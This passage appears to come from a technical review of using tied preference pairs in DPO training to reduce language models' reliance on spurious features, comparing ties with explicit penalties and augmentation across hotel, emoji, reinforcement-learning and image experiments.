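Moya and colleagues also used DPO to fine-tune the language model Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to choose the better of two hotels. A hotel's true value depends on its price, distance, star rating and amenities. Seven other details, such as building age and lobby size, do not affect the value but correlate with it almost perfectly in the training data.

Each tie is a pair of hotels of nearly equal value with one random label. In a high-contrast tie, one hotel has the most attractive spurious details and the other has the least attractive. In a low-contrast tie, the spurious details follow the hotels' values, so the details are nearly equal too. The table gives accuracy on 2,000 test pairs per condition, so the sampling error is about one percentage point.

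| Ties added | Correlation kept | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed | Estimated spurious weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% | 0.79 |
| Low-contrast | 91.2% | 81.9% | 76.9% | 0.52 |
| 10% high-contrast, 90% low-contrast | 90.8% | 84.1% | 81.7% | 0.37 |
| 25% high-contrast, 75% low-contrast | 89.4% | 83.4% | 83.2% | 0.26 |
| High-contrast | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% | 0.29 |

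The last column is a rough estimate of s, the weight the model gives to spurious details, calculated from the accuracies with the correlation kept and reversed. It assumes that the model compares hotels by their difference in value, plus s times their difference in spurious details, plus a random error, and that all three terms are normally distributed. An s of 1 would mean that the spurious details count as much as the true value.

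The paper is inconsistent about the share of ties. The main text defines α as the share of strict pairs and gives α = 0.3 for this experiment, which would mean 70% ties. The appendix, which has the full settings, gives α = 0.7, so the correct share is 30%, or about 2,140 ties added to 5,000 strict pairs. One accuracy in the table also looks wrong. The overall accuracy without ties is 74.0%, but it should lie between the accuracy when the first hotel is better (74.5%) and the accuracy when the second is better (77.8%).

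Low-contrast ties raised accuracy on reversed correlations by 12.7 points, more than half of the 22.5-point gain from high-contrast ties. A purely directional account cannot easily explain such a large effect. In the linear theory, the curvature that a tie adds grows with the square of its spurious difference. If the spurious details in low-contrast ties differ by a tenth as much as in a typical strict pair, the ties add less than half a percent to the curvature in that direction.

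Moya and colleagues suggest that the random labels and small differences in value act as a weak regularizer. In a log-linear model, however, uniform shrinkage would not be enough, because multiplying all weight changes by the same factor leaves the ranking by implicit reward unchanged.

The low-contrast ties may instead improve the model's use of the causal features. Two hotels can have the same value because one is cheaper and the other is closer to the destination. A tie between them penalizes a model that gives too much weight to either price or distance. A model that weighs the two more accurately would rank hotels better once the spurious details stop helping. This explanation fits the results with the correlation removed, where all four sets of ties gave accuracies between 82% and 84%. The linear theory omits this effect because it assumes that tied responses have identical causal features,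 not just equal value.

Longer training could also contribute. At eight pairs per step, adding the ties lengthens the run from 625 steps to about 890. Adding 2,140 strict pairs instead would control for this. Using only ties between hotels with identical prices, distances, ratings and amenities would keep the ties from teaching the model about trade-offs. The paper reports neither control. It concludes that more data alone does not remove spurious reliance in language models, but all of its language-model runs use the same 5,000 strict pairs.

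**Removed and reversed correlations.** High-contrast ties gave the best accuracy on reversed correlations but were no better than other ties when the correlation was removed. A perfect reversal is easy for a model with a small spurious weight, because the spurious details exactly mirror value but count for less, so value always determines the choice. When the correlation is removed, the details are random and can sometimes outweigh a small difference in value. This can explain only part of the pattern, because the rough model behind the last column predicts 87% for high-contrast ties with the correlation removed, about four points above the actual result.

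In another experiment, Moya and colleagues varied the share of ties whose spurious details were unrelated to value. Accuracy on reversed correlations rose from 64.1% without ties to 75.5% with 10% ties and 86.4% with 50%, and the standard deviation across five runs fell from 2.9 to 0.9 points. About 560 of these ties helped nearly as much as 2,140 low-contrast ones, so contrast matters, although low-contrast ties also work.

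### Selected ties and margins on new pairs

In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya and colleagues repeated the hotel task in a different form and added a second task. The model now responds with complete hotel profiles, and each tie pairs a profile with a copy that differs only in the seven spurious details. The second task uses real pairs of safe and unsafe answers from a public safety dataset, and the safe answer is always preferred. The researchers inserted up to eight blue diamond emojis into each answer, and in training the safe answer usually has more. Each tie pairs a safe answer with the same answer without emojis.

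They trained the same Llama model on 5,000 strict pairs and up to 2,000 ties, giving each tie one random label. The table compares ties chosen at random with ties chosen for having the largest margins under a model trained only on strict pairs. The typical margin is the root mean square margin over 4,000 ties not used in training or selection.

| Ties added | Hotels, reversed | Hotels, removed | Hotels, typical margin | Emojis, reversed | Emojis, removed | Emojis, typical margin |
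|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 random | 74.6% | 85.7% | 2.3 | 59.3% | 77.5% | 2.3 |
| 500 with the largest margins | 92.1% | 92.9% | 1.2 | 68.4% | 81.3% | 1.4 |
| All 2,000 | 95.3% | 95.8% | 0.7 | 75.5% | 84.0% | 0.8 |

Without ties, accuracy on hotels was 30.5% when the correlation was reversed and 73.4% when it was removed, and the typical margin was 5.2. On emojis, accuracy was 71.1% when the correlation was removed, and the typical margin was 4.5.

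The most informative result is that the model's margins on new ties shrank, so training on ties made it less sensitive to the spurious details. If the model had instead learned to prefer unattractive details, its accuracy on reversed correlations would also have risen, but its margins on new ties would have stayed large. The effect extended to new hotels and new answers, so the model had not merely memorized the ties.

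These tasks make this easier than it would be in ordinary preference data, where ties would have to cover more varied differences. The seven hotel details rise and fall together in 85% of the training profiles, so they act almost like a single feature, and the emoji task has only one. When the training correlation still held, using all the ties reduced accuracy on the emoji task from 96.1% to 92.6%, while accuracy on the hotel task stayed at about 98%.

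In the emoji experiment, selecting ties may have helped mainly because it picked the largest edits. If the reward is linear in the number of emojis, the ties with the largest margins are those that remove seven or eight emojis. The quarter of ties with the most emojis has an average squared difference about 1.7 times that of all ties, so 500 of them should add as much curvature as roughly 870 random ties. In the experiment, 500 selected ties did slightly better than 750 random ones. A developer who can choose the size of the edits might get much of this benefit by making large ones, without ranking any ties.

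**Adding ties after preference training.** In the runs above, the model trained on the ties and the strict pairs together from the start. Moya and colleagues also tried adding ties to a model already trained on the strict pairs. With 100 selected ties, this gave 67.3% accuracy on reversed hotel correlations, compared with 55.9% for training on both from the start. With all 2,000 ties, it gave 80.2%, compared with 95.3%.

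Unexpectedly, the typical margin on new hotel ties rose from 5.2 before training on any ties to 5.7 after continued training with all of them. Accuracy with the correlation removed still rose from 73.4% to 86.9%. The results on emojis were similar. The model evidently became more sensitive to quality without becoming less sensitive to the spurious details.

The shape of the tie penalty may help explain this. At a margin of 5.2, a balanced tie has a pull of 0.49, close to its maximum of 0.5, while the ridge penalty m²/8 would have a pull of 1.3. Continued training also repeats all the strict pairs, which can raise those margins further. In a new run, the ties act while the margins are still small. Moya and colleagues suggest that the model trained on strict pairs becomes a poor starting point once the developer adds many ties, but they did not test this explanation.

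**A larger model.** They repeated the experiment once with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model of about four billion parameters from another developer. It relied more heavily on the spurious hotel details than Llama did. Without ties, its accuracy on reversed correlations was 12.7%. This rose to 27.2% with 500 random ties, 62.6% with 500 selected ties and about 82% with the full pool. The corresponding accuracies on emojis were 63.4%, 71.1% and about 80%. Hotel accuracy fell from 55.7% with 300 selected ties to 46.0% with 400 before rising again, so a single run gives only a rough idea of the effect.

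### Added data compared with explicit penalties

Neither paper on training with ties compares ties with an explicit penalty of the same strength. The first leaves comparisons with other methods to future work, and the second describes changes to the data and to the loss as complementary.

Replacing balanced ties with the exact penalty log(2cosh(m/2)) would leave training unchanged. In these experiments, however, each tie has one random label, so the same replacement would measure how much the random labels degrade the results. Using the ridge penalty m²/8 on the same pairs would test whether it matters that ties pull large margins toward zero less strongly than the ridge penalty does. This difference should matter little in new runs that end with typical margins below 1, but it could matter a lot when a developer adds ties to a model whose margins are already around 5.

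*Selective Tie Learning* also reports an experiment on a small network like the one described above, in which the loss in every run includes an explicit but uniform ridge penalty on all the weights. With this penalty alone, the mean squared margin on new ties was 2.77. Adding 500 random ties reduced it to 1.49, and adding 500 selected ties reduced it to 0.82. The ties therefore removed spurious reliance that this ridge penalty had left in place. Moya and colleagues did not vary the strength of the penalty, but a stronger one would also have restrained the network's use of causal features.

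In preference training, Park and colleagues' length penalty controls one known feature of a language model's responses. The penalty shifts the weight on length instead of shrinking it, so a fair comparison would use synthetic pairs in which the shorter answer wins, not balanced ties.

A penalty on the difference between the rewards of a response and its paraphrase is closer to a tie. If the penalty is c·m², where m is that difference, it has the same curvature at m = 0 as 8c balanced ties on the same pair, but the two match only near m = 0.

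**Copies and penalties in reinforcement learning.** *Revisiting Data Augmentation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Jiang and Weng, 2024) compares added data and explicit penalties more directly, using simulated robots that learn to move from camera images. A critic network, Q, predicts the total future reward of an action, and an actor network, trained alongside it, chooses the actions. Shifting an image by a few pixels should not change the output of either network.

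Let s be the original image, s′ a shifted copy, a the action and y the critic's training target. One explicit method adds a penalty on the difference between the critic's two predictions:

(Q(s, a) − y)² + c(Q(s′, a) − Q(s, a))².

This penalty has the same form as that of a balanced tie at small margins. A second version compares the prediction for the copy with the target instead:

(Q(s, a) − y)² + c(Q(s′, a) − y)².

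Hu and colleagues show that the second version is data augmentation. It equals 1 + c times the average loss on a dataset in which a share c/(1 + c) of the images are shifted copies. They prefer it to the first version because the added term also trains the critic towards its target. Readers can therefore learn little about what a method does from whether researchers call it a penalty or augmentation. The second version corresponds to adding edited strict pairs, not ties.

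Shifted copies are less reliable for training the actor. Training on a copy moves the actor towards the actions that the critic rates highly for that copy, so copies make the actor invariant only if the critic is already invariant. An explicit penalty on the KL divergence between the actor's action distributions for two shifted copies does not depend on the critic being invariant.

Hu and colleagues tested adding the penalties to training on shifted copies. In a task where a simulated figure learns to run, the KL penalty reduced the divergence between the actor's choices for two copies from 0.293 to 0.099. It also reduced the standard deviation of the critic's targets across shifts from 0.225 to 0.183. Adding tangent propagation, the slope penalty described earlier, made the critic's loss more stable.

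They then compared the full method with an existing augmentation method, SVEA, on five tasks with distracting video backgrounds. The full method had the higher average score on all five, including one task where it scored 448 and SVEA scored 338. Some of the differences were small relative to the variation between runs. Like Rifai and colleagues' results on digits, these experiments suggest that penalties can improve on added data even when both target the same invariance.

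In *Data augmentation instead of explicit regularization*, Hernández-García and König (2018) compared augmentation with two standard regularizers, dropout and weight decay. Weight decay is a ridge-like penalty on all the weights. They trained three kinds of image network on three datasets of photographs. The table gives the average relative improvement in accuracy over networks with no augmentation or regularizers.

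| Augmentation | Without weight decay and dropout | With weight decay and dropout |
|---|---|---|
| None | Baseline | 3.0% |
| Light: mirroring and small shifts | 8.5% | 7.9% |
| Heavier: also rotation, scaling and changes in brightness | 8.7% | 7.9% |

In Hernández-García and König's experiments, networks trained with augmentation alone did as well as networks that also used weight decay and dropout, or slightly better. The averages may overstate how well these regularizers worked, because they leave out one network whose accuracy fell by 6.2% with them. When there were fewer training images, networks with the regularizers lost more accuracy than networks with augmentation alone.

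These results suggest that using knowledge of the task works better than uniform shrinkage, but they do not show that adding data works better than penalties in general. Training on mirrored photographs teaches a network which changes to ignore, whereas weight decay and dropout do not. A fairer test would penalise the network's sensitivity to the same changes, as Moskalev and colleagues did with rotated digits. Their penalty made the network more consistent than augmentation did, but less accurate.

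### Artificial correlations and ordinary data

The tie experiments use correlations strong enough to make ordinary preference training fail. Cues that are weaker or that the model is less likely to learn may do less harm, leaving less for ties to repair. Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, studied how often such cues cause problems. They trained Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters on nine artificial datasets. In one, the preferred answers contained an irrelevant date. They compared DPO with two other training methods, using datasets in which either 10% or 90% of the pairs had the unwanted pattern.

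When the share rose from 10% to 90%, accuracy fell sharply in some tasks, hardly changed in others and occasionally rose. DPO was relatively robust on mathematics problems. On several tasks that required answering questions about a document, its accuracy was about 30–34%, compared with 40–48% for ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred answers.

One of the largest drops came from a dataset in which every preferred answer declined to answer the question. The problem there is a lack of suitable examples. Balanced ties would not supply them, because ties only reduce the model's preference for one response over another. Shuieh and colleagues did not test ties or penalties, so their results show only that the size of the problem varies.

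The tie experiments also avoid the hardest practical step, which is finding responses of equal quality. Changing a building's age in a hotel profile leaves the hotel's value unchanged by construction, and removing emojis leaves every word of an answer intact. But shortening a real answer or making it less flattering may change how useful it is. The developer must also know what the unwanted feature is before making such edits. Moya and colleagues suggest starting with a bias already observed in a trained model, and they leave open what to do when the feature is unknown.

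The earlier results for Crome and RRM are the closest evidence from ordinary preference data. Both methods use tied pairs whose responses can differ in many ways at once, so the results do not show whether the ties penalized the intended directions.

It is also unclear how the benefit changes with model size. Qwen3-4B relied more on the spurious hotel details than the smaller Llama model and recovered less with the full set of ties, but the models also differ in developer and training. Shuieh and colleagues found some signs that larger models are more robust to spurious patterns but considered the evidence inconclusive. Testing several sizes of the same model, with the same ties and a matched penalty, would separate the effect of size from the effects of developer and training.
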